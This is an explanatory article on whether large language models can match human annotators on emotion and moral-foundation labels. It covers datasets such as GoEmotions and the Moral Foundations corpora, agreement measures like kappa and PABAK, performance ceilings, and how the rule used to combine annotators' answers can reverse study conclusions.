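# Can large language models match human annotators on emotion and moral-foundation labels?

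## The labels, the datasets and the ways of asking a model

Text annotation means reading texts and assigning them labels from a fixed list. Psychologists, political scientists and computational linguists use it to measure things in large amounts of writing, such as the share of angry replies under a news story or the number of tweets about a protest that appeal to loyalty. Traditionally, the labels come from annotators, who may be crowd workers, trained students or experts following a set of instructions. Large language models can now label texts faster and far more cheaply, so researchers want to know whether a model's labels can replace a person's. This is hard to judge for emotions and moral concerns because people often label the same text differently, even under the same instructions.

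The coding guide that Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published with their labelled tweets in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* includes the sentence "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." They point out that a reader who takes the writer for a secular liberal worried about reproductive rights would probably label it fairness, while a reader who takes the writer for a conservative Christian might label it purity. The words alone don't settle which label applies, and the emotion is just as ambiguous. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) defines anger for its annotators as strong displeasure, disgust as revulsion or strong disapproval, and disapproval as an unfavourable opinion. All three fit the sentence, so careful annotators could choose different labels without making a mistake.

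Suppose ten people each choose one moral foundation for that sentence, and six choose purity while four choose fairness. A model that always answers "purity" matches the majority label. It also agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time, whereas two annotators drawn at random from the ten agree with each other only 47% of the time. By that measure the model looks better than a person, but its answers don't show that four of the ten people chose fairness. A model whose answers over many runs split 60 to 40 between purity and fairness would reproduce the disagreement almost exactly, but 40% of its answers would differ from the majority label. So "matching human annotators" can mean agreeing with an individual person, agreeing with the reference label (the single label that researchers build from several people's answers), or reproducing the spread of those answers, and a model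 that does better on one of these can do worse on another.

### Moral Foundations Theory

The moral labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed to explain why moral intuitions vary within and between societies. They propose that people everywhere share a small set of moral concerns, called foundations, but that cultures and individuals weigh them differently. Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice. Care, opposed to harm, covers kindness and the dislike of other people's pain. Fairness, opposed to cheating, covers justice and rights. Loyalty, opposed to betrayal, means standing by one's group. Authority, opposed to subversion, covers respect for legitimate leaders and for tradition. Sanctity, opposed to degradation and called purity in some datasets, is the concern to keep the body and sacred things from contamination.

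These categories overlap. A tweet about praying for a sick friend might express sanctity, care or both. People also express a foundation's virtue and its vice differently. A call for compassion and a demand to end suffering both belong to care, but they are different kinds of statement. Hoover and colleagues therefore label virtues and vices separately. Later researchers often merge each pair to get five yes-or-no labels, as *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) does. Merged labels are easier to predict and to compare across datasets, but they don't distinguish a tweet that condemns betrayal from one that praises patriotism.

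### Five datasets

Five sets of human labels come up repeatedly in this literature. GoEmotions and *EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022; first released in 2017) cover emotion, and the other three cover moral foundations. The counts below come from each dataset's original description.

| Dataset | Texts | Where they come from | Labels | Annotators | Answers per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 58,009 comments | Reddit | 27 emotions, plus neutral | 82 native English speakers from India | 3, or 5 if the first 3 shared no emotion |
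| EmoBank | 10,062 sentences | Headlines, blogs, essays, fiction, letters, newspapers, travel guides | Valence, arousal and dominance, each from 1 to 5 | Crowd workers in six English-speaking countries | 5 for the writer's emotion, 5 for the reader's |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 35,108 tweets | Seven topics on Twitter | 10 virtues and vices, plus nonmoral | 13 trained undergraduates | At least 3 |
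| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 16,123 comments | 12 subreddits | 8 moral categories | Trained annotators | At least 3 |
| News annotations behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | 2,995 articles | Ten online news outlets | 5 foundations, one per reader and article | 854 crowd workers in the United States | Roughly 3 or 4 readers for most articles |

The GoEmotions annotators saw each comment alone, without its author, its subreddit or the thread around it. They marked the emotions they thought the writer expressed. They could choose several, but only ones they felt reasonably confident about, and chose neutral if there were none. Before annotation, Demszky and colleagues filtered out much offensive material and used a pilot model to reduce the share of the most common emotions, but admiration still appears about 30 times as often as grief. Demszky and colleagues also warn that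 the annotators' shared background is likely to affect the labels, since all 82 were English speakers from India and Reddit's users are disproportionately young men.

Most of EmoBank's sentences have no emotion categories. Only the news headlines, about 1,200 of them, have ratings for six basic emotions such as anger and joy, which come from an earlier project. EmoBank's own annotators rated valence (how positive or negative the feeling is), arousal (how calm or excited) and dominance (how much in control) on scales made of small cartoon figures. Buechel and Hahn collected every rating twice, once for the writer's emotion and once for the emotion the sentence would evoke in a reader. For example, a headline reporting that Italy has beaten France in a World Cup final may be neutral for the journalist but emotional for readers in either country. Even the reader ratings are guesses about other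 people, because annotators had to judge how an average reader would feel, not how they felt themselves. About a tenth of the ratings gave the lowest value on all three scales. Buechel and Hahn considered most of these fraudulent, removed them, and averaged the rest.

Moral language is rare on Twitter, even under topics such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election or Hurricane Sandy. For each topic, Hoover and colleagues therefore used a measure of word similarity to pick the 500 tweets closest to each virtue and vice, and then added 500 others. The undergraduates who labelled the tweets went through repeated training sessions and discussed their early disagreements. They were told not to adopt rules of thumb that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgement. Under the coding guide, they had to stay close to what a text explicitly expresses and avoid speculating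 about its author. Ten of the 13 placed themselves on the liberal side and two on the conservative side, which may have affected how they labelled texts on subjects such as abortion.

The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus extends the same approach to longer comments on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Its labels split fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they earn), and add a "thin morality" label for comments that make a moral judgement without drawing on any particular foundation.

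The researchers chose not to train the news annotators at length because they held that moral judgements are quick intuitions, which a large crowd captures better than a few experts do. They recruited annotators to resemble the US population in gender and political affiliation. For each article, an annotator received one randomly chosen foundation and highlighted every passage that seemed to express it. Each annotator had 15 articles drawn at random and five more that everyone read, and 557 of the 854 finished the whole set. The dictionary uses these highlights to weight each word by how often people connected it with each foundation. Assigning one foundation at a time complicates scoring a model on the same passages, because an annotator looking for loyalty leaves a passage about cruelty unmarked, and the blank is not evidence that the passage lacks a care concern. With three or four readers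 per article and five foundations, many articles had nobody looking for a given foundation.

Later papers give slightly different counts for all three moral datasets. For example, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) lists 33,686 tweets and 23 annotators for the Twitter corpus, and 654 annotators for the news articles. Different releases and filtering probably explain most of the discrepancies. A difference of a thousand tweets hardly affects a score, but the number of annotators matters more in a study that ranks a model among them, as *Beyond Human Judgment* does.

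### Ways of asking a model

In the zero-shot condition, the model receives instructions and a text but no labelled examples. For emotion, the instructions could be as short as "Which of these 28 labels describe what the writer of this comment expresses?" Skorski and Landowska used a prompt nearly as short for moral foundations. They cast the model as an expert in moral psychology, listed the five foundations with their opposites, and asked for true or false for each. The prompt contained no definitions and nothing from the coding guide about explicit and implied meaning. The undergraduates who labelled the tweets had both, plus weeks or hours of discussion with one another, so a gap between their labels and the model's could come from the instructions as much as from any difference in reading ability.

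In-context learning means adding labelled examples to the prompt while the model's weights stay unchanged. The prompt might include a line such as "Guilty of doing this tbph: remorse", a real item from GoEmotions, before the comment to be labelled. Examples can convey conventions that are hard to put into words, such as how strong a complaint must be to count as anger rather than annoyance.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out reasoning before it gives its label. Researchers could add "First explain what the writer objects to and why, then choose the labels" to the prompt. They can combine this with labelled examples, which may also include reasoning.

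A fine-tuned classifier, by contrast, is a language model, usually a much smaller one, whose weights researchers have adjusted on the dataset's own labels until its predictions come close to them. Demszky and colleagues did this with BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, using about 43,000 of their comments for training and the rest for tuning and testing. Skórski and Landowska trained a newer relative, Microsoft's DeBERTa, on four-fifths of each moral corpus, which for Twitter means about 28,000 labelled tweets. A classifier trained this way can learn the habits of one group of annotators, including habits that no instruction mentions. This helps it more on new texts labelled by the same group than on other datasets. When Skórski and Landowska trained DeBERTa on one corpus and tested it on the other, its scores fell for every foundation.

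The classifier produces a probability for each label, and researchers choose the threshold above which the label counts as present. Lowering the threshold identifies more true cases but also produces more false positives. The prompted models in both moral-foundation studies returned only true or false, so researchers couldn't adjust this trade-off by changing a threshold.

### Scores

Most scores in this field come from four counts. For example, 50 of 1,000 texts might have the reference label "sanctity". A model might mark 75 texts as sanctity and get 30 of them right.

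| | Reference has sanctity | Reference lacks sanctity |
|---|---|---|
| Model marks sanctity | 30 true positives (TP) | 45 false positives (FP) |
| Model does not mark it | 20 false negatives (FN) | 905 true negatives (TN) |

"True" and "false" here mean only agreement or disagreement with the reference label. If the model correctly labels a sanctity concern that the annotators overlooked, that label still counts as a false positive.

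| Score | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 935 / 1,000 = 0.935 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 30 / 75 = 0.40 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.48 |
| Jaccard score | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 30 / 95 = 0.32 |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 50 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 950 = 0.047 |
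| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | 0.78 |

Precision is the share of the labels the model assigns that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference labels that the model also assigns. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average closer to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by labeling everything or only the most obvious cases.

An accuracy of 93.5% is lower than that of a program that never marks sanctity, which is right on the 950 texts without the label and so reaches 95%. That program has a recall of zero, an F1 of zero by the usual convention, and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Real datasets can be even more imbalanced. In the hate-speech portion of the Twitter corpus, the annotators' majority vote gave the purity label to 6 of 4,961 tweets, so never marking it would be 99.9% accurate.

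Scores for several labels can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose the same model also labels care, which 400 of the 1,000 texts carry, and finds 320 of them with 80 false positives, for an F1 of 0.80. Macro F1 is the mean of the per-label scores, which counts rare labels as much as common ones and here gives 0.64. Micro F1 pools the counts for all labels before computing a single score, which gives 0.76 because care supplies most of the cases. The BERT classifier that Demszky and colleagues trained had a macro F1 of 0.46. Its F1 was 0.86 for gratitude, which people tend to express with the word "thanks", and 0 for grief.

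Papers on emotion often compute a Jaccard score for each text, which is the number of labels the model and the reference share divided by the number that appear in either. If the reference has anger and the model answers anger and disgust, the score is one half. EmoBank's ratings are numbers on a scale and need other measures, typically Pearson's correlation and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's rating and the reference rating. A model that rated every sentence one point too high would have a perfect correlation and a mean absolute error of 1.

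F1 and balanced accuracy can differ widely on the same labels. In the sanctity example, the F1 of 0.48 looks poor, while the balanced accuracy of 0.78 looks respectable even though the model is wrong more often than right when it marks the label. Its 45 false positives outnumber its 30 correct marks, which lowers precision and therefore F1, but they are a small fraction of the 950 texts without the label, so they have little effect on balanced accuracy. F1 also depends on how common the label is. If half of the 1,000 texts carried it and the model made errors at the same rates, balanced accuracy would stay at 0.78 but F1 would rise to 0.73. An F1 from a dataset where sanctity is rare is therefore not comparable with one from a dataset where it is common.

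## How far people agree, and what ceiling that sets

F1, balanced accuracy and the other scores count a model's answer as correct only when it matches the reference label. But the annotators who chose that label often disagreed, and where they did, a model can read a text well and still be marked wrong. The ceiling this sets on a model's score depends on how often the annotators agree and how many of them voted. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same answers.

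### Agreement coefficients

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of texts on which two annotators give the same answer. It is a poor guide for rare labels, because two people who leave nearly every text unmarked will agree on nearly every text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each labeled texts at random but used each label as often as they actually do. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

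Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from everyone's pooled answers would differ. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped texts. It can also weight disagreements by size, so a 1 against a 5 on EmoBank's valence scale can count more than a 2 against a 3.

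PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is simpler. For a yes-or-no label,

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

This is what kappa would be if chance agreement were always one half, however rare the label is.

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each read the same 100 texts and look for a rare label.

| | B marks the label | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the label | 2 | 4 |
| A does not | 4 | 90 |

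The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 texts, so PABAK is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. Each applies the label to 6 texts, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, and alpha is also about 0.29. If the label were common, with 46 texts that both mark and 46 that neither marks, the same eight disagreements would give a kappa of 0.84, equal to PABAK.

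For the rare label, a PABAK of 0.84 overstates agreement. When one annotator marks a text, the other marks it too only a third of the time, and two people who each marked 6% of texts at random would reach a PABAK of 0.77. But kappa is unstable here because it depends heavily on very few texts. If B had marked one more of the texts that A marked, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42, while PABAK would rise from 0.84 to 0.86. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, James (2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and looking at the pattern of disagreements as well as the coefficient. For a rare label, readers can learn more from the four counts in the table than from either coefficient.

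### Agreement on the datasets

Skorski and Landowska calculated PABAK for each foundation in the three moral datasets.

| Foundation | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Any moral content | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

For sanctity, these values mean that two annotators gave the same answer about 92% of the time on Reddit, 79% on Twitter and 72% on news. The label's rarity on Reddit may explain most of the higher agreement there. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), who first described the dataset in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, found that only 323 of its 16,123 comments carry the label by majority vote. They report mostly low values for Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, but medium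 or high values for PABAK, and they attribute the gap to the rarity of moral language.

If each Reddit annotator marked sanctity in 6% of comments, a PABAK of 0.83 would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.25. If each found some moral content in 40% of comments, the PABAK of 0.38 for "any moral content" would correspond to a kappa of about 0.35. So the label with the highest PABAK on Reddit could easily have less agreement beyond chance than the label with the lowest. Comparing PABAK across platforms is risky for the same reason. Hoover and colleagues picked tweets close to each virtue and vice, which probably makes sanctity more common in their sample and lowers its PABAK.

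Agreement also depends on how annotators are chosen. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then kept the five who did best, judged partly on how well they agreed with the others. Trager and colleagues warn that focusing on maximising agreement can inflate it by suppressing real variation in how people read moral language.

The agreement score of 1.00 for "any moral content" in news is an artefact. The dataset keeps only what annotators highlighted for their assigned foundation, so every stored label counts as a yes to "any moral content" and annotators cannot disagree. If someone read the same passage and saw nothing moral in it, the dataset has no record of that. Skorski and Landowska call the category unreliable when a dataset contains only positive labels, because nobody can tell a true negative from moral content that went unlabelled.

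The news values for the separate foundations are doubtful for a related reason. Suppose the data count each highlight as a yes for the annotator's assigned foundation and a no for the other four. With foundations assigned at random, two people who highlight the same passage would then differ on care 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), because one was looking for care and the other wasn't. That alone gives a PABAK of 0.36, and the actual values run from 0.33 to 0.44. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with a sentence that three people highlight while looking for care, authority and loyalty. They are recorded as disagreeing completely, though all three might have agreed if they had been free to choose any label. The low news figures are therefore weak evidence that crowd workers with brief online training read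 moral language less consistently than extensively trained students do.

For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues report that at least two annotators shared a label on 94% of comments and at least three did on 31%. The 94% is high partly because any overlap counts, and because two more people labelled a comment whenever the first three shared no label, which gave more chances of a match. Kappa, which they calculated from two randomly chosen ratings of each comment, is much lower, averaging 0.29 over the 27 emotions. It ranges from 0.75 for gratitude to 0.10 for grief, with love at 0.56 and nervousness at 0.14.

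Rarity explains only part of that range. Annotators agree more on fear, an infrequent label (kappa 0.39), than on annoyance, a frequent one (0.19). Ratings of annoyance and anger correlate strongly, so two people may well agree that a writer is displeased and differ only on how much. The list of emotions also favours agreement, because Demszky and colleagues used two pilot rounds to drop emotions such as boredom and calmness that annotators seldom chose or could not agree on.

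### Why annotators disagree

Mokhberian and colleagues use three tweets to illustrate why annotators disagree. One is about Freddie Gray, a Black man who died in 2015 after being injured in Baltimore police custody. It reports that the police beat him, that he was unarmed, and that he needed spinal surgery and died. Harm, cheating, betrayal and nonmoral each got two votes, and authority and subversion got one each. Most of these labels fit, since the tweet describes an injury, an abuse of power and police conduct, and an annotator who thinks it merely reports events can reasonably choose nonmoral.

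Another tweet consists of the slogan "no justice, no peace". Annotators labelled it degradation and nonmoral. Mokhberian and colleagues consider both labels unrelated to the text and give the tweet as an example of error or ambiguity. In the remaining tweet, also about Gray, the writer is delighted that six officers have been arrested and asks who the thugs are now. Mokhberian and colleagues argue that the label for this tweet depends on whether the annotator supports the police. Letting annotators choose several labels helps with the report of Gray's death, and checking for careless answers helps with the slogan, but neither would settle a difference of opinion about the police.

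To find such cases automatically, Mokhberian and colleagues calculated two quantities. Entropy measures how widely the votes on a text are spread. It is minus the sum of p × log p over the labels, where p is each label's share of the votes. It is zero when everyone picks the same label and about 2.5 bits for the tweet about Gray's death. The silhouette coefficient applies to a single annotator's label. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label and b is its average distance from texts with the nearest different label. A low value means the text resembles texts to which people usually give some other label.

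They then removed growing shares of the data and trained a classifier on the rest to predict the majority label. Removing the labels with the lowest silhouette values improved the classifier's F1 and accuracy on all three moral datasets, but removing the same amount at random did not. Removing the texts with the highest entropy helped on Twitter, hardly helped on Reddit and did not help on news. Many news passages were highlighted by only one annotator, so their entropy is zero even if that annotator was wrong.

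This shows that both measures can pick out labels that are hard for a classifier to predict, but it is weaker evidence that those labels were mistakes. Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which removed difficult cases from the test set too, so some of the improvement may come from an easier test. An unusual but defensible reading can also have a low silhouette value. They acknowledge that such filtering could remove the answers of particular demographic groups, and suggest balancing it across groups.

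### What a perfect model could score

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as the most a model can achieve, but this limit doesn't always hold. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a comparison of annotators and classifiers across 13 languages, is that agreement "approximates an upper bound for a classifier performance". The intuition is that if people can't agree on the answer, a machine trained on their answers shouldn't do better. A small calculation shows where this reasoning fails.

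Suppose every text has a true yes-or-no answer, and three annotators are each right 80% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no, with independent errors. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right (0.512) or exactly two are (0.384), for a total of 89.6%. Using the majority vote as the reference label therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

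A perfect model therefore matches the reference 89.6% of the time. This ceiling is more than 20 points above the agreement between two people. An outside person who is also right 80% of the time matches the reference when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of the time. The same formula gives 81.7% for a model that is right 90% of the time.

A panel member matches the majority label more often than an equally able outside annotator, because the member's own vote helped form that majority. A member differs from the majority only when the other two members agree on a different label. This happens in 16% of texts, so a panel member scores 84%.

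| | Right about the text | Matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 89.6% |
| Panel member | 80% | 84.0% |
| Very good model | 90% | 81.7% |
| Outside person | 80% | 73.8% |

The very good model makes half as many mistakes as the panel members and still scores below them. To match their score, it would have to be right about 93% of the time. With five annotators, the problem is smaller but remains. The ceiling rises to 94.2%, a panel member scores 81.4% and the outside person scores 76.5%. Tests of whether a model can replace an annotator avoid the panel member's advantage by comparing both the model and the annotator with the same remaining annotators.

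Agreement between two people is lower than the ceiling because it includes the mistakes of both. A perfect model is marked wrong only where the reference is wrong. Even if the reference is a single annotator, a perfect model would match it 80% of the time, while a second person would match it 68% of the time. Agreement can still help estimate the ceiling. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses the link between annotators' observed agreement and their accuracy, which researchers can't observe. In this simple example, PABAK equals (2 × accuracy − 1)², so a PABAK of 0.36 implies an accuracy of 80%. The formula assumes that people are as accurate on texts with the label as on texts without it, which is doubtful for rare labels.

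Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim that agreement sets a ceiling in journal articles, university lectures and a textbook's slides, and tested it with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled items yes or no, with yes becoming more likely as a single measured quantity increased. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, a simple statistical model learned from those labels, and all three then labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the model's average kappa with the annotators was about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16. The model did better because, unlike the annotators, it always gave the more likely answer.

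The result held across a broad range of settings, including ones where the two annotators had different thresholds for saying yes. A model can still fall short of human agreement if it lacks information that the annotators use. Richie and colleagues also found that models tended to score lower when annotators agreed less (the correlation between agreement and F1 was 0.48 in the basic simulation), which may be why so many people treat agreement as a limit.

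### Comparisons in published studies

Real data show the same pattern. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained annotators rated 60 chatbot replies to distressed Reddit users. They agreed poorly on one of the measures, how far each reply endorsed the user's own view of events, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 (the weighting penalises large differences more than small ones). Two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the two experts. Chi and colleagues explain that averaging reduces each annotator's quirks, and that the coefficients "should not be interpreted as the LLM judges outperforming the human annotators".

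A standard formula from test theory gives a rough ceiling for the models' scores. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of two experts' ratings has a reliability of 2r / (1 + r), and a perfect rater would correlate with that average at the square root of this number. For endorsement, the experts' reliability of 0.40 gives a ceiling of about 0.76, which the models did not reach. For how soothing the replies were, a reliability of 0.80 gives a ceiling of about 0.94, and the models scored 0.67 and 0.72. The models therefore came closer to the ceiling on endorsement, although they scored slightly higher on soothing. These estimates are loose because there were only 60 replies, and the confidence interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

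*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) makes a similar comparison for moral foundations in images, each labelled by three people. For care, the annotators' alpha was 0.417, and a trained classifier's kappa with the majority label was 0.451. For authority, alpha was 0.217 and kappa was only 0.024. The higher kappa for care doesn't show that the classifier beats a person, because the two numbers compare different things. The annotators reached no consensus on care for about 15% of the images, and these images lower alpha but can't lower kappa because they have no majority label.

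The opposite error is to make a model look closer to people than it is. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) asked three crowd workers and three language models whether a given emotion was dominant in each of a set of passages from old books. All three people agreed on 62.6% of passages, and the majority of the models matched the majority of the people on 58.1%. The researchers conclude that the models' consensus "operates within the range of observed annotator variability".

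Unanimity among three people (62.6%) is a much stricter test than agreement between two answers (58.1%), so the two percentages can't be compared directly. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between two of these annotators is 62.6% plus a third of the remaining 37.4%, or about 75%. The models' 58.1% compares two majorities, so the fair human counterpart is how often the majorities of two groups of three people would agree. If people make independent mistakes at a constant rate, that would be about 89% of the time. A coin toss would match the human majority on about half the passages, so 58.1% is a weak result.

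The figures for single emotions support this reading. On passages that tested for sadness, people were unanimous 80.7% of the time, the highest share for any emotion, yet the models' majority label matched the human majority only 53.3% of the time. Human disagreement can't explain much of that mismatch. For sarcasm, people were unanimous on 24.7% of passages, about as often as three coin tosses would all match, while the three models were unanimous on 94%. The models' agreement on sarcasm is weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a labelling tendency.

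### Shared mistakes and texts with no single right answer

The 80% example assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. But people with similar backgrounds, the same training and the same missing context may well misread the same texts. Suppose all three annotators get the same 10% of texts wrong, perhaps because the writer is being sarcastic, and are independently right 88.9% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time overall. Any two of them now agree on 82% of texts instead of 68%, but the majority label of all three, which serves as the reference, is right on only 86.9% instead of 89.6%.

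A perfect model would now score 86.9%. A model that makes the annotators' shared mistake but is right about everything else would score 96.9%, even though it is wrong about a tenth of the texts. A model can therefore score high against the reference by reproducing a group's mistakes, and a classifier fine-tuned on the same group's labels could easily do this. Adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would make the same mistake.

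Some texts may have no true answer. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, criticises the usual practice of minimising disagreement because it assumes that a single ground truth exists. If 60% of a large population reads the earlier sentence about abortion as purity and 40% as fairness, and neither group is mistaken, the best a model can do is always answer purity. It then agrees with a random person 60% of the time, with the majority of three people 64.8% of the time, and with the majority of five 68.3% of the time. With very large panels, agreement approaches 100%. The ceiling rises with the size of the panel even though people's readings haven't changed, so it depends on the voting procedure as well as the text.

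Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, calculates separate ceilings for scoring against one random annotator, against a majority and against the whole spread of answers. With a random annotator as the reference, the lowest possible error on a text is 1 minus the share of people who choose the most popular label. That share is hard to estimate because GoEmotions has only 3.4 answers per comment on average. If a population splits 70 to 30 on a comment, three people will give the same answer 37% of the time, and a simple count would then suggest that the comment isn't ambiguous.

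With the emotions grouped into seven broad classes, Inoshita estimates the lowest possible error at 25.8% to 39.1%, depending on how the estimate corrects for the small number of answers. This would limit accuracy to between about 61% and 74%. Treating part of the disagreement as careless annotation can lower the error estimate to 19.7%. Depending on the method, the estimated share of a GoEmotions classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranges from 38% to 103%, where a figure above 100% would mean that the classifier already does better than is possible. Inoshita concludes that no single estimate can establish whether a model has reached the ceiling. The only claim that holds under the study's strictest checks is that at least about a third of the classifier's errors are unavoidable.

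## How the reference label is built, and two opposite verdicts on moral foundations

A model's score also depends on the rule that combines several people's answers into one reference label. For moral foundations, this rule can decide whether a study finds that models do worse or better than people. Skórski and Landowska published one study of each kind in 2025. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* concludes that models overlook much of the moral content in texts, especially loyalty and sanctity, and that fine-tuned classifiers do better. *Beyond Human Judgment* concludes that models typically rank in the top quarter of annotators and miss far less than people do. The two studies share the Twitter and Reddit corpora and one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

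### Three ways to combine answers

A label counts as present under the majority rule if most annotators chose it, and under the any-annotator rule if at least one did. If one of three annotators marks a comment as sanctity, the reference label is "no" under the first rule and "yes" under the second.

The majority rule discards any label that only one annotator gave, which is a real loss if moral language is subtle and annotators often overlook it. It also leaves few examples of rare labels, such as the 323 sanctity comments in the original Reddit corpus. The any-annotator rule keeps these lone labels, but it also keeps every mistake, and mistakes add up as more people read a text. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that tweets in the Twitter corpus have between three and eight annotations each. If each annotator independently gives the sanctity label to 3.7%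 of the texts that lack sanctity, the rule wrongly labels 10.7% of those texts with three annotators and 26% with eight.

Both rules count every annotator equally. The Dawid–Skene model, proposed in 1979, instead weights each annotator's answers by how reliable that annotator seems to be. It assumes that each text has one true answer, which nobody observes, and that each annotator makes mistakes at a steady rate. It estimates the label's prevalence (the share of texts that truly carry it) and a confusion matrix for each annotator. For a yes-or-no label, the matrix is determined by two numbers, the annotator's recall and false positive rate.

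Suppose 10% of comments express sanctity. Annotator A is cautious, finding half of the true cases and wrongly marking only 1% of the other comments. Annotators B and C are both liberal with the label, finding 80% of the true cases but also marking 25% of the others. B and C mark a comment and A doesn't. To get the probability that the comment expresses sanctity, multiply the prevalence by the chance of each person's answer, once for each possible truth:

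sanctity present: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.032

sanctity absent: 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.056

The probability is 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.056), or about 36%. Two of the three annotators marked the comment, but they are the two who often mark comments wrongly.

| Who marks sanctity | Any-annotator rule | Majority rule | Dawid–Skene probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Present | Absent | 5% |
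| Only A | Present | Absent | 28% |
| B and C | Present | Present | 36% |
| A and B | Present | Present | 83% |
| All three | Present | Present | 98% |

Nobody knows the error rates beforehand, so they have to be estimated from the same answers. A program can start from a rough guess, such as the majority labels, and calculate each annotator's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to calculate a probability for every text, recalculates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

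Skorski and Landowska also set priors, which are starting assumptions that the data can overrule. They treat every prevalence as equally plausible and assume that each annotator is right about 80% of the time, both on texts with the label and on texts without it. The assumption about accuracy counts for only as much as two and a half answers, so it has little effect for someone who labelled thousands of texts. Their program then searches for the most probable combination of prevalence and error rates, and they take the miss rates of people and models from the resulting confusion matrices.

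The method treats annotators as reliable when their answers fit the pattern of everyone else's, because the data contain no outside check. It also assumes that annotators err independently, so it counts a misreading shared by two of them as evidence that they are right.

### One model, two sets of results

In *The Moral Gap*, Skórski and Landowska used the any-annotator rule. They tested several models from Anthropic and OpenAI against DeBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on labels built by the same rule. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska used the Dawid–Skene model and tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, adding the news annotations as a third dataset. These are the error rates for the Reddit corpus, with the false negative rate (misses) before the false positive rate (false alarms):

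| Foundation | Claude Sonnet 4, any-annotator rule | Claude Sonnet 4, Dawid–Skene | Average person, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6% / 19.2% | 5.3% / 15.2% | 42.4% / 5.3% |
| Fairness | 49.3% / 20.1% | 12.3% / 27.2% | 40.9% / 9.4% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% / 10.0% | 8.7% / 19.5% | 52.4% / 5.4% |
| Authority | 57.3% / 14.4% | 16.5% / 17.2% | 56.5% / 5.3% |
| Sanctity | 69.5% / 6.4% | 7.9% / 9.5% | 55.4% / 3.7% |

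The gap is just as large on Twitter, where Claude missed 64.6% of sanctity labels under the any-annotator rule and 7.8% under Dawid–Skene. Across all three datasets, the models in *Beyond Human Judgment* missed 19.4% of moral labels on average, while people missed 52.7%. The models had a higher false positive rate, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

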